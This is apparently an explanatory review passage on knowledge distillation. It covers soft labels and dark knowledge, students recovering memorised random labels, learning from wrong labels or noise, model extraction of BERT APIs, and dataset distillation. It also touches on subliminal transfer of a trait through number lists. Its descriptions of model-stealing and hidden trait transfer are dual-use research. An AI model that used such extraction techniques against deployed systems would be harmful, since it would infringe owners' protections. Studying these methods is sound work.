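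The best temperature depends on the student's size. Higher temperatures give more weight to the teacher's most negative logits. Ordinary training hardly constrains these logits, so they may be mostly noise, and a small student has little capacity to spare for them. In the digit experiments by Hinton and colleagues, students with at least 300 units in each hidden layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8. Students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4.

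### A digit the student never saw

Those experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units. It trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each step, and on images shifted by up to two pixels. It made 67 test errors. A smaller network with two hidden layers of 800 units made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's probabilities at temperature 20. The soft labels thus removed 72 of the small network's 79 extra errors, even though it never trained on shifted images.

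Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it still recognised about 87% of the threes. Most of its errors came from a low bias for "3", the constant that the network adds to that class's logit whatever the image. After the researchers raised this bias by 3.5, the student got only 14 threes wrong, or 98.6% right, while errors on the other digits rose from 73 to 95.

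A more extreme version kept only the 7s and 8s. The student got 47.3% of the test images wrong at first. Lowering the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6 reduced this to 13.2%, even though the student had seen images of only two of the ten digits.

The slides show why this is possible. One 2 resembles a 1 and little else, while another resembles a 0, a 3, a 7 and an 8. When the teacher gives "3" a higher logit for some 2s, 5s and 8s than for others, the student learns which strokes raise that logit. A real 3 has many of those strokes at once. But no training image has "3" as its most probable class, so the student's logit for "3" is too low overall. Adding a constant to it can largely correct this.

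The researchers chose these constants by looking at test performance, but this couldn't have taught the student the shape of a 3, because each constant is a single number. An online reproduction, cybertronai's *MNIST distillation with omitted digit "3"*, avoided using test performance by setting the constant so that the student's average probability for "3" matched the share of 3s in the full training set. Its student, trained on soft labels alone, recognised 91.9% of test 3s before the correction and 97.8% after it, compared with 97.4% for the teacher.

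Dark knowledge of this kind can pass between unrelated networks, whereas the owl preference in subliminal learning mostly needed a shared base model. The original student could not have shared its teacher's starting weights, because networks with 1,200 and 800 units per layer have different numbers of weights. In their speech experiments, Hinton and colleagues averaged ten networks that differed only in their starting weights, so a student could have shared those weights with at most one of them. Averaging raised accuracy on short slices of speech from 58.9% to 61.1%, and a single student of the ensemble reached 60.8%.

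The training targets also still included the missing digit's logit. The student was trained on no 3s, but each of the more than 50,000 other images came with the teacher's score for how much it looked like a 3. That makes the result less mysterious than learning digits from auxiliary logits, which don't stand for any digit.

### Learning which class from probabilities within each class

*Subclass Distillation* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2020) addresses a practical limitation of soft labels. With only two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so a soft label contains just one independent number. To give the student more to learn from, the researchers had the teacher learn its own subclasses within each class.

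In one MNIST experiment, the digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 form the other. The teacher has ten outputs, one for each of five subclasses per class, but it is trained without digit labels. A single softmax turns the ten logits into probabilities, and the probability of each class is the sum of its five subclass probabilities. The main loss depends only on these sums. A second loss term rewards the teacher for using different subclasses for different images, and the learned subclasses largely match the digits.

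The same method worked on CIFAR-10, with its ten classes divided into two groups of five. A student trained on the binary labels without distillation reached 89.1% accuracy on the binary task. Conventional distillation raised this to 90.1% and subclass distillation to 91.4%, about the same as training on the true ten-class labels (91.3%). The subclass-distillation student could also sort images into the original ten classes with 68.3% accuracy, although neither it nor its teacher had trained on those labels.

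In a further MNIST experiment, Müller and colleagues applied a separate softmax to each group of five teacher logits. Each group's probabilities then added up to 1, so the totals no longer indicated whether the image belonged to the first class or the second. The student trained on both sets of probabilities and on no binary labels, yet its error rate on the binary task was only 2.06%. The error rate was 1.57% for a student trained on the binary labels alone and 0.93% with full subclass distillation.

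The student is never trained to give a binary answer, so it matters how one is computed. Müller and colleagues compute class predictions by putting all ten logits through one softmax and adding the five probabilities in each group, and they describe no other method for this experiment. The answer therefore depends on how high one group's logits are compared with the other's, which the training loss does not measure directly. Adding 100 to all five logits in a group would leave that group's own softmax unchanged but make every binary answer the same.

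Müller and colleagues call the success surprising and do not explain it in detail. A likely explanation is that the slopes within each group add up to zero, so training raises some of a group's logits while lowering others and has little direct effect on their average. Suppose that, for an image of a 7, the teacher puts most of the 5-to-9 group's probability on one subclass and spreads the other group's probability more evenly. The student might then produce logits of 8, −2, −2, −2 and −2 in the 5-to-9 group and 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 in the other. Both groups average zero, but a softmax over all ten logits gives the 5-to-9 group 99.6% of the probability.

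If this is right, the targets still contained the binary label, encoded in which of the two sets was more sharply peaked. The student was a plain fully connected network and its teacher was convolutional, so the student did not need the teacher's starting weights to learn the label. Müller and colleagues compare the result to the missing 3. In both cases, the student learned an answer that no hard label had given it, using outputs shaped by the teacher's training on the same task.

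### Labels with no pattern to learn

Similarity between classes could explain all the results so far. A 3 shares strokes with an 8, so a student can partly work out one from the other. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) removed this possibility by training a teacher on random labels, which it could only memorise.

In the simplest experiment, the researchers scattered points on a plane and gave each point one of three labels at random. A teacher network with 100 hidden units memorised them all. Student networks then trained on 60% of the points and were tested on the other 40%, which only the teacher had seen. Students trained on hard labels got about 30% right, roughly what guessing would give, while those trained on the teacher's soft labels got about 50%. With 20 possible labels, students got about 6% right after training on hard labels and about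 66% after training on soft labels.

Although the labels had no pattern, the teacher's function did, because it had to fit boundaries around all the points with a limited number of weights. Its probabilities at one point therefore also depended on labels elsewhere. A student that imitates those probabilities can end up with similar boundaries, including around points it has not seen.

Behrens and Zdeborová next used a task that does have a rule. A small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The teacher trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Networks often memorise such sums long before they learn the rule, so the researchers could stop training at three stages. One teacher had hardly learned anything beyond its training examples, another had begun to generalise, and the last had learned the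 rule completely. The researchers then trained each student on some of its teacher's examples and tested it on the rest, as well as on sums that neither network had trained on.

At temperature 10, as students of the earliest teacher saw more of its examples, their accuracy on the held-out memorised sums reached 100%, but their accuracy on new sums only approached the teacher's poor score. They had copied the teacher so closely that they did not learn the rule, even after training five times as long as the teacher had. At temperature 0.1, where soft labels are almost hard labels, the students' performance no longer depended on which teacher they had. With enough examples, they eventually learned the rule and did better than a teacher that had only memorised. High temperatures did help students whose teacher had learned the rule. These students needed fewer examples and generalised almost at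 once.

### When a student can work out the whole teacher

For logistic regression, Behrens and Zdeborová could calculate when a student has enough information to recover everything. With two classes, this model has a single logit, which is a weighted sum of the $d$ numbers in the input:

$$z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_d x_d$$

The sign of $z$ gives the class. A hard label therefore reveals only whether the sum is positive or negative, but the exact logit gives an equation for the unknown weights. If the teacher has memorised $n$ random points and the student receives the logits for a fraction $\rho$ of them, the student has $\rho n$ equations. Once there are at least $d$, it can solve for all the weights and then reproduce the teacher's answer to any input. The teacher, for its part, can memorise random labels perfectly only up to about two points per weight, a limit known since the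 1960s. Full recovery of memorised labels is therefore possible when

$$\frac{1}{\rho} \le \frac{n}{d} \le 2$$

With 1,600 weights and a student that sees 80% of the points, the theory predicts a threshold of 2,000 points in total. In the experiment, the student got at least 99% of the held-out 20% right when there were about 2,016 points or more. Below the threshold, it can still do better than chance because its equations narrow down the weights without fully determining them. The inequality also implies that a student with fewer than half the points can never recover such a teacher completely. This student solves the equations directly instead of learning step by step, so it has no starting weights to share with the teacher.

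Networks with a hidden layer behave less smoothly. With 500 hidden units and 100 classes, some students at first fitted their soft labels imperfectly and did only somewhat better than chance on held-out points. Then their accuracy on training and held-out points jumped to 100%. Just before the jump, their training accuracy was about the same as that of students trained on soft labels shuffled among points of the same class. Behrens and Zdeborová infer that there are two kinds of solution, one that memorises individual soft labels and another that matches the teacher's function.

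They also looked for where the soft labels held information about a class. A student trained without any inputs from one class still recognised many held-out members of it. But its accuracy on that class collapsed when they kept those inputs and instead set the class's entry to zero in the soft labels of all other classes. This fits the missing-3 experiment, where the student had no 3s but did have the probabilities for "3". Removing even the smallest of the 100 entries from every soft label seriously damaged a student that would otherwise have matched its teacher.

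The effect also appeared in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random classes. Students that saw 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences classified 21.3%, 52.4% and 65.2% of the rest correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The teacher and students all began as pre-trained GPT-2 models, so shared starting weights may have contributed, a possibility the logistic experiment ruled out. An earlier workshop paper, *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data* (Behrens, 2025), also found leakage when students learned from similarities between a teacher's internal representations, and when the teacher's training data were randomised real-world data.

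### How much leaks in ordinary data

Such leaks could be a privacy problem, since developers sometimes use distillation to avoid training a released model directly on private data. In 2023, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues showed that distillation alone offers only limited protection against attacks that test whether a particular example was in the training data.

Results with natural text are more reassuring. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million web texts. They trained two smaller models, with 1.4 billion weights each, on the same texts, one in the ordinary way and the other (the student) on the teacher's next-token probabilities. They counted a text as memorised if a model, given 50 tokens from it, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 1,955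 texts that the ordinary small model had not, and the student memorised only 18 of them. (Training on text the teacher had generated raised this to 50.) Overall, the student memorised 0.07% of the texts and the ordinary model 0.17%.

Borkar and colleagues also found that raising the temperature reduced memorisation, the opposite of what happened with random labels. But the two experiments measure different things. Behrens and Zdeborová's students had about as much capacity as their teachers and could recover the teacher's function. Borkar's student was much smaller than its teacher and was trained on the actual text. If it can't match the teacher's certainty about a difficult passage, soft labels allow its predictions to stay uncertain, whereas hard labels keep pushing it towards the exact words. A higher temperature puts even less pressure on it to memorise them.

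Luo et al. (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, studied whether a teacher trained on a benchmark's test questions passes the answers to a student. They found that distillation mostly removes this contamination in classification tasks, though more of it remained when the training and test data differed more. Soft labels can therefore transmit memorised facts, but a student may receive very few of them in realistic settings.

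### Why soft labels help

Researchers still disagree about why soft labels improve students. One explanation is that they regularise the student, which means they discourage it from fitting its training examples too closely. Label smoothing does this without a teacher. For ten classes, it might give the right answer a target of 0.91 and each wrong answer 0.01. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (2019) proves that distillation is a form of label smoothing with learned targets. In the paper's experiments, students that learned from themselves or from hand-made soft labels did about as well as students distilled from a stronger teacher.

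Regularisation is certainly part of the benefit. In Hinton and colleagues' speech experiments, a network trained with hard labels on 3% of the data peaked at 44.5% accuracy and then got worse. With soft labels on the same data, it settled at 57.0%, close to the 58.9% of a network trained on all the data. But the teacher that supplied the soft labels had trained on all the data, so the student may also have gained from what the teacher learned from the other 97%.

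An experiment with smoothed teachers makes it hard to attribute all of distillation's benefit to regularisation. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) reports that label smoothing lowered a digit classifier's error rate to 0.59%, but that a student trained by this classifier had an error rate of 0.91%. The student in the original MNIST experiment had an error rate of 0.74%. The smoothing probably made the teacher give all wrong answers similar probabilities, which would erase the information about which 2s look like 3s.

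Similarity between classes is the explanation suggested by the BMW example. *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) makes it more precise by subtracting the slope for a hard label from the slope for a soft one. At temperature 1 these are $q_i - y_i$ and $q_i - p_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, so the difference is

$$(q_i - p_i) - (q_i - y_i) = y_i - p_i$$

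For a wrong class this is $-p_i$. Compared with a hard label, a soft label therefore pushes up each wrong class's logit in proportion to the teacher's probability for that class, so the student learns which classes the teacher treats as similar.

Much of what a teacher's probabilities reveal about similarities between classes may come from the data rather than the teacher. *What Do Students Learn?* (Kang and Kim, 2026) compared a teacher's average probabilities for wrong classes with the mistakes of a smaller network trained without a teacher. The two had a correlation of about 0.85 across the 100 classes of an image collection. The paper also found that distillation made students rely on fewer, more widely useful features. Ordinary networks used about 71 features per image on average, compared with 60 for students and 59 for teachers. Learning the teacher's similarities therefore seems to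 have a regularising effect, which supports both explanations.

Similarity can't be the whole explanation either. *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (2023) points out that distillation also works with two classes, where there is only one wrong answer and no other to compare it with. On the two-class version of CIFAR-10, for example, conventional distillation gained one point. The further gain from subclasses suggests that similarities help when the teacher can express them.

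*Born Again Neural Networks* (2018) raises another possibility, that soft labels simply give more weight to examples on which the teacher is confident. That might improve a student's accuracy on classes it has seen, but reweighting examples of other digits could not by itself teach a student to recognize a 3.

The remaining explanation is that soft labels constrain the student enough for it to recover the teacher's function. With $N$ classes, a hard label contains at most $\log_2 N$ bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten digit classes. A soft label contains $N-1$ independent numbers, each of which constrains the student's weights. This explanation covers the random labels, where classes have no natural similarities and regularisation could not raise held-out accuracy above chance.

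In practice, students rarely recover the whole function. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students often make quite different predictions from their teachers even when they have the capacity to match them. When the researchers added artificial images to the training set, students agreed with their teachers more but became less accurate. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that, on small image datasets, students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation, though agreement never reached 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relationship between agreement and performance in language models.

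Regularisation, similarity between classes and recovery of the teacher's function probably all improve accuracy, by amounts that depend on the task. Recovery of the function matters most for subliminal learning, because the same function produces a teacher's preference for owls and its number lists. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) therefore treats the effect as expected when students train on full next-token probabilities, and as a puzzle when they see only sampled tokens. Even with full probabilities, the amount of data alone would not explain the effect. The logistic student needed at least one exact logit for every weight, and its training inputs were of the same kind as its test inputs. A student of the owl-preferring teacher has billions of weights, sees perhaps 10,000 short lists of numbers, and then answers questions about animals. Those lists are far too little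 data to determine the teacher's function from scratch, so the student must already have most of it.

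## Learning a task from wrong labels and unrelated inputs

The student that recognised a 3 without having seen one still trained on real digits, most of them with sensible labels. Wallace (2019) removed both advantages in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, one of the Distill responses to Ilyas and colleagues. In one experiment, a network learned to classify photographs from a training set in which every label was wrong. In another, a network learned to read digits from pictures of clothing. Wallace used these experiments to argue that the mislabelled pictures used by Ilyas and colleagues had taught a new network through a special case of distillation.

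### Three training sets without a correct label

Wallace first trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data. It classified 62.5% of the training images and 63.1% of the test images correctly. Wallace then replaced all 50,000 training labels with the network's predictions and removed the images it had classified correctly. That left 18,768 unaltered photographs, each with a wrong label.

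A new ResNet-18 with random initial weights trained on these for 50 passes. It then classified 49.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Its margin over guessing was about three quarters of the old network's.

This is possible because the wrong labels follow a pattern. Engstrom and colleagues, replying for the original paper, suggest that a half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on a green background "frog". A new network trained on this label learns that green suggests a frog, which is often true of real frog photographs. If Wallace had drawn the wrong labels at random, the only pattern would have been that an image never has its true label. A network that learned this would do worse than guessing.

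Wallace used a toy problem without even patterns like the green background. He scattered 32 points at random in a square with sides of length 1 and gave each point one of two labels at random. A small network learned all 32 labels. Wallace then looked for adversarial examples by shifting points up to 0.12 along each axis to places where the network changed its answer. He trained a new network on the shifted points, with the changed answers as labels, and it classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly.

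Guessing would get 23 or more right only about 1% of the time. Copying the label of the nearest shifted point would often do worse than guessing, since a point's own shifted version has the wrong label. The new network had instead learned a boundary that loosely matched the old network's. This is a single run with 32 points, so it illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

For the last experiment, Wallace trained a simple convolutional network on MNIST until it classified 99.1% of test digits correctly. The network then classified the training images of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. Wallace kept only the network's top prediction for each picture, so one dress was labeled "8". A new network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels classified 91.04% of real test digits correctly, although it had never trained on a digit. Normalizing the clothing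 pictures with the mean and variance of MNIST images raised this to 94.5%.

All these labels were hard labels, so the new networks were never trained on the old network's probabilities for wrong answers. They could learn only from which pictures the old network grouped under each digit.

### Features, weights and the old network's answers

In each of Wallace's datasets, the label is the old network's prediction for that input. The same is true of the mislabelled bird pictures whenever the attack succeeds, because the perturbation makes the old network predict "cat", which is also the label. Training on either kind of dataset is therefore distillation with hard labels on unusual inputs. Wallace concluded that a new network can learn from an old one's errors without any adversarial perturbations.

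Engstrom and colleagues accepted the experiments but interpreted them differently. They replied that their own result held across network designs, so the old network could have passed only features, not weights, to the new one, and that this "feature distillation" was what they had proposed. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the old network, the new one would have learned features that are useless on real photographs. They added that ordinary training could be seen as distilling features from the people who labelled the images.

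The point about weights is correct, but it doesn't contradict Wallace, who wrote that the new network partly recovers the old one's features. The new networks in these experiments started from their own random weights. Distillation also doesn't require the weights to match, since the student is often smaller than its teacher.

The two sides disagree about whether those features have to be useful in real data. Perhaps enough of the old network's answers would let a new network recover its function, whether or not that function is useful. Wallace's toy problem is some evidence for this, since its labels follow no rule. Behrens and Zdeborová's later experiments with memorised random labels are much stronger evidence that this can happen.

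Engstrom and colleagues cited Nakkiran's dataset as evidence against this idea. Its labels also matched the old network's predictions almost every time, but a new network trained on it failed on real photographs.

This is a good argument against the claim that any large set of the old network's answers is enough. It is a weaker argument against distillation in general, because what a new network learns depends on its inputs. A new network could fit Nakkiran's labels from the visible shapes alone, and Nakkiran had chosen perturbations that other networks ignored.

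The two accounts are compatible if each is limited to what it explains. Distillation explains how wrong labels can contain information about a task, since they come from a network that has learned it. It also correctly predicts that training on unperturbed pictures can work. The feature-based account explains why a new network learns more from some of the old network's answers than from others. The new network readily picks up patterns that it could also have learned from real data, but often misses quirks specific to the old network.

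The clothing experiment seems to need both explanations. A digit classifier responds to strokes and curves, and pictures of clothing contain edges that may resemble them. Engstrom and colleagues offer the same kind of explanation here as for the green frogs, but neither they nor Wallace identified the features involved.

Engstrom and colleagues also argued that large networks are too flexible for a limited number of answers to determine their function. Relatively few answers narrow down a linear classifier because it has few weights, but a large neural network can fit even arbitrary labels on its whole training set, which means that many different functions agree with the old network on every training image. As an example, they cited *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), in which Milli, Schmidt and colleagues failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random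 noise. Other experiments with noise can help show whether that failure reflects a basic limit.

### Training images made of noise

Researchers had a practical reason to try inputs without content. An organisation may release a trained network but keep its training data private, so anyone who wants to distil the network needs other inputs. Distilling a network without its original training data is called data-free distillation.

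Lopes, Fenu and Starner (2017), in *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*, stored summaries of how the teacher's units had responded to its training images. They then fed the teacher random noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the responses matched the summaries. On MNIST, a student trained on the adjusted images reached 68.75% accuracy when the summaries covered only the output layer, and 91.24% when more detailed summaries covered pairs of layers. Distillation on real digits reached 95.74%. The adjusted images were attempts to rebuild the training data, so they were more related to the task than Wallace's clothing pictures.

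For simple tasks, the noise needs no adjustment. Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, copied classifiers using images in which each pixel was randomly on or off. The copies scored 96% on MNIST's handwritten digits and 82% on KMNIST's cursive Japanese characters.

Photographs are harder to learn from noise than handwritten digits are. In *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty, 2020), students trained on uniform random noise reached 81.62% accuracy on MNIST digits but only 14.38% on CIFAR-10 photographs. One reason was that the CIFAR-10 teacher put most noise images into a few classes, so the student learned little about the boundaries of the others. When the researchers selected noise images so that the teacher's answers covered all classes about equally, accuracy rose to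 92.88% on MNIST and 31.30% on CIFAR-10. Adding data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 67.40%.

Nayak and colleagues also tried real images from unrelated tasks. With augmentation, a student trained only on street-view house numbers classified 72.33% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while a student distilled on CIFAR-10's own images reached 81.78%. *The Augmented Image Prior* (2021) reports that a student trained on altered pieces of a single picture reached 94.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.26% for distillation on the full dataset.

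Milli and colleagues trained new networks on old networks' predictions for up to 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, in which each pixel value is drawn from a bell curve. Copies of a small convolutional network reached 71% accuracy on MNIST but only 11% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Predictions for 10,000 real images were enough to reconstruct the same CIFAR-10 network.

Milli and colleagues were mainly interested in a richer kind of answer, the gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel affects the network's output. For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient is $w$, so a single query reveals every weight. Learning a one-layer model of MNIST images from predictions alone takes 784 queries, one for each pixel. When they used gradients on noise, the copy of the small CIFAR-10 network reached 50% accuracy after ten queries. The noise images could therefore reveal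 a good deal about that network, but each prediction gave too little information.

### Why noise failed in deeper networks

In 2020, *Neighbourhood Distillation* (2020) still held that deep networks could not be successfully distilled as a whole from unstructured Gaussian noise. Raikwar and Mishra (2022), in *Discovering and Overcoming Limitations of Noise-engineered Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, traced much of the problem to batch normalization, a step that many image networks use to keep the responses of their units in a standard range. For a unit with response $h$, it computes

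$$\hat{h} = \gamma\,\frac{h - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the unit's responses, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the network computes the mean and variance from the current batch of images. Afterwards, it normally uses running averages of these values from training.

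Suppose a unit's responses to photographs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, while its responses to noise have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If $\gamma$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0, normalizing the noise responses with the mean and standard deviation from photographs gives values around −2, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Many networks then set negative values to zero, which would erase nearly all of the noise responses. Raikwar and Mishra did find that most units in a late layer of their teacher hardly responded to noise.

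Their solution was to use the mean and variance of the current batch of noise. In the example, the responses would then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as they do for photographs, and about half would remain positive. With a ResNet-34 teacher that scored 93.3% on CIFAR-10, students of three designs achieved these test accuracies:

| Student | Noise, averages from photographs | Noise, current batch | CIFAR-10 photographs |
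|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 13.2% | 87.1% | 92.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 13.5% | 86.0% | 92.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 12.4% | 82.5% | 90.6% |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same change raised a student's accuracy from 1.2% to 65.7%.

*The Knowledge Within* (Haroush, Hubara and colleagues, 2019) had already warned that batch normalization can make distillation on noise fail. Its student was a lower-precision version of the trained teacher, so it started with approximately the teacher's final weights and only needed correcting, whereas Raikwar and Mishra's students started with random weights and had to learn the whole task.

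Their students still needed some information from real photographs. A student that had adapted to noise scored close to chance on photographs until its batch normalization used means and variances computed from photographs. A few hundred unlabelled images were enough for this. The method doesn't apply to networks without batch normalization.

The result considerably weakens the argument that Engstrom and colleagues based on Milli and colleagues' failure. A ResNet-18 can learn most of a larger network's skill from Gaussian noise, so noise can be informative enough to train networks of this kind. However, Raikwar and Mishra changed how the teacher processed noise and drew new noise images at every training step, whereas Milli and colleagues stopped at 10,000 images. Although many functions can fit the same set of answers, training does not choose among them arbitrarily and can settle on one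 that works for photographs.

*IDeaL* (2026) found that students learned much less from pure Gaussian noise than from structured synthetic images known as "dead leaves". Optimising the noise images helped considerably.

### Nonsense text

A student can also learn a language task from text that makes no sense. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) used BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of ordinary text. The teacher was a BERT model fine-tuned for a particular task. The researchers gave it strings of random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary and fine-tuned another BERT model, the student, on its answers.

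In the simplest task, the model classifies a sentence as positive or negative. The teacher assigned a 76.54% probability of being negative to one string that included the words "remote Program finance add broader protection". After training on 67,349 such strings, the student classified 90.1% of real sentences correctly, compared with 93.1% for the teacher.

More complex tasks needed inputs with some structure. To teach the student whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the researchers made the second string by replacing three words of the first. The student reached 76.3% accuracy on real sentences, compared with the teacher's 85.8%. For questions about a passage, they built each question from words in a random passage, starting it with a word such as "what" and ending it with a question mark. The student scored 79.1 and the teacher 90.6 on F1, which measures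 how well their answers overlap with the correct ones. Training on ten times as many nonsense questions raised the student's F1 score to 85.8. But training with random words failed on yes-or-no questions.

To test whether people could make sense of the nonsense questions, the researchers trained five teachers that differed only in their random seeds and selected questions that all five answered identically. Three people matched the teachers' exact answers to these questions only 22% of the time, compared with 77% for the correct answers to real questions. The participants mostly looked for words shared by the question and passage, which explains part of the signal but not most of the answers.

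The five teachers also provide evidence on the dispute between Wallace and Engstrom. They usually agreed on real questions, with an average F1 of 90.4 between their answers, but this fell to 41.2 on random-word questions. Students learned more from the questions on which the teachers agreed. This fits the feature-based account, in which behaviour shared by separately trained networks is easier to pass on than one network's quirks.

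The student copied only part of the teacher's function. Measured against the teacher's answers, its answers had an F1 of 78.1 on real questions but only 50.5 on new nonsense questions of the kind it had trained on.

When students learned from BERT's answers to nonsense, prior knowledge of language mattered much more than sharing BERT's base model. XLNet, a different pre-trained language model, scored 80.9, slightly above the BERT student's 79.1. A network without any pre-training scored only 43.2, although it reached 70.3 when it trained on BERT's answers to real questions.

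A shared base model may still have helped a little. On the sentence-pair task with inputs based on Wikipedia text, a student built on the smaller version of BERT scored 75.7% when its teacher used the same version and 72.5% when its teacher used the larger one, even though the larger version generally performed better. The two versions also differ in design, so this doesn't show that shared weights caused the advantage.

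### What the labels still say about the task

In all these experiments, the labels name the classes of the task the student learns. A picture of a dress has nothing to do with digits, but its label "8" comes from the outputs the old network used to recognise digits. If Wallace had swapped "3" and "8" throughout the labels, the new network would have learned to call real 3s "8" and real 8s "3". By contrast, each target in the owl teacher's data is part of a number list, and none of the numbers stands for an animal.

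These students also did not need their teacher's starting weights, whereas transferring the owl preference mostly required them. Some students, such as the BERT ones, had the same starting weights as their teacher, but the new networks in Wallace's image experiments began with their own random weights, and XLNet learned from a BERT teacher. Training on noise images is therefore not enough to make an experiment an example of subliminal learning. In the digit-recognition version of subliminal learning, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes it, the student trains on noise and sees neither the digit labels nor the teacher's class logits.

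## Dataset distillation: training images made for one network's starting weights

In dataset distillation, researchers decide what a network should learn and then compute training data that will teach it. By contrast, nobody had designed Wallace's clothing pictures for the network that learned digits from them. *Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method, partly to find out how far a training set can be compressed. The researchers replaced MNIST's 60,000 training images with ten synthetic ones. A network trained on those ten classified 94% of test digits correctly, compared with 99% after full training, but only because the researchers had computed the images for that network's starting weights.

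Hinton's distillation inspired the method and its name. Here, though, the researchers compress a dataset instead of a model, and they need no teacher.

### Training the pixels

The researchers start with a few images of random noise, each with a fixed label, and a network with weights $\theta_0$. The network takes one ordinary training step on the synthetic images $\tilde{x}$, with step size $\tilde{\eta}$:

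$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \tilde{\eta}\,\nabla_{\theta_0}\, \ell(\tilde{x}, \theta_0)$$

They then measure the loss of the updated network on real images, $\ell(x, \theta_1)$. If a synthetic pixel $p$ had been slightly brighter, the training step would have been slightly different, and so would this loss. The chain rule gives the size of the effect by adding up the contributions of all the weights:

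$$\frac{\partial \ell(x,\theta_1)}{\partial p} = \sum_k \frac{\partial \ell(x,\theta_1)}{\partial \theta_{1,k}} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta_{1,k}}{\partial p}$$

Gradient descent then changes the pixels and the step size to lower the loss on real images. The network's weights return to $\theta_0$, and the procedure repeats. When training has several steps, the researchers differentiate through all of them, which requires much more memory and computation.

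For example, suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and predicts a target by multiplying its input by $w$, and $w = 3$ fits the real data best. Training starts at $w = 0$ with a step size of 1, using one synthetic example whose input $d$ is initially 1 and whose target is fixed at 1. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to $w$ is $d(dw - 1)$, which is $-d$ at the start, so one step moves the weight from 0 to $d$. Raising $d$ therefore brings the trained weight closer to 3, and gradient descent on $d$ raises it until $d = 3$.

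The finished example pairs an input of 3 with a target of 1, although the best model would predict 9 for that input. The target is wrong for the real data, but training on the example moves this model's weight to exactly the right value. The example doesn't work for a model that starts at $w = 1$, because the slope is then $3 \times (3 - 1) = 6$ and the step takes the weight to −5.

### Known and unknown starting weights

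Wang and colleagues also make images for networks whose starting weights they don't know. They draw many sets of random weights, train a network from each set on the same synthetic images, and adjust the pixels to lower the total loss. They then test the images on 200 networks with new random weights.

Ten images were enough to reach 94% on MNIST from known weights, while 100 images took networks with unknown weights to only about 80%. With 100 images in both cases, the accuracies were:

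| | Known starting weights | Unknown starting weights | Best result with real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.6% | 79.5% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.0% | 36.8% | 23.4% |

The last column is for networks trained for the same number of steps on selected or averaged real images. On MNIST, the synthetic images made for unknown starting weights were only 2.4 points better than simple averages of each digit, and their accuracy varied between networks with a standard deviation of 8.1 points. On CIFAR-10, their advantage was 13 points, so they contained some information that was useful to networks that weren't used to make them.

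Wang and colleagues report that images made for one set of weights often look like random noise. They explain that these images encode the weights as well as the data. Images made for many sets of weights show recognisable digits or, for CIFAR-10, objects such as a ship, though the images for the earliest training steps still look noisier than those for later steps.

Wang and colleagues also computed images for networks that had already been trained, which is closer to the fine-tuning of the owl student. They took a network trained on house numbers and adapted it to MNIST with 100 synthetic images. Accuracy rose to 96.2% when they made the images for that network's exact weights. When they made images for networks trained on house numbers in general, and tested them on other such networks, average accuracy rose from 51.6% to 85.2%. Cluster averages of real digits did about as well, at 85.8%,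 so the synthetic images beat them only when the researchers knew the network's weights.

### Why a few examples cannot suit every starting point

For a linear model, Wang and colleagues proved that one training step can reach the best weights from every starting point only if there are at least as many synthetic examples as input dimensions. The model predicts a target from $D$ numbers, each multiplied by a weight. Put the inputs of the $M$ synthetic examples in the rows of a matrix $\tilde{X}$ and their targets in a vector $\tilde{t}$. One step on the average squared error gives

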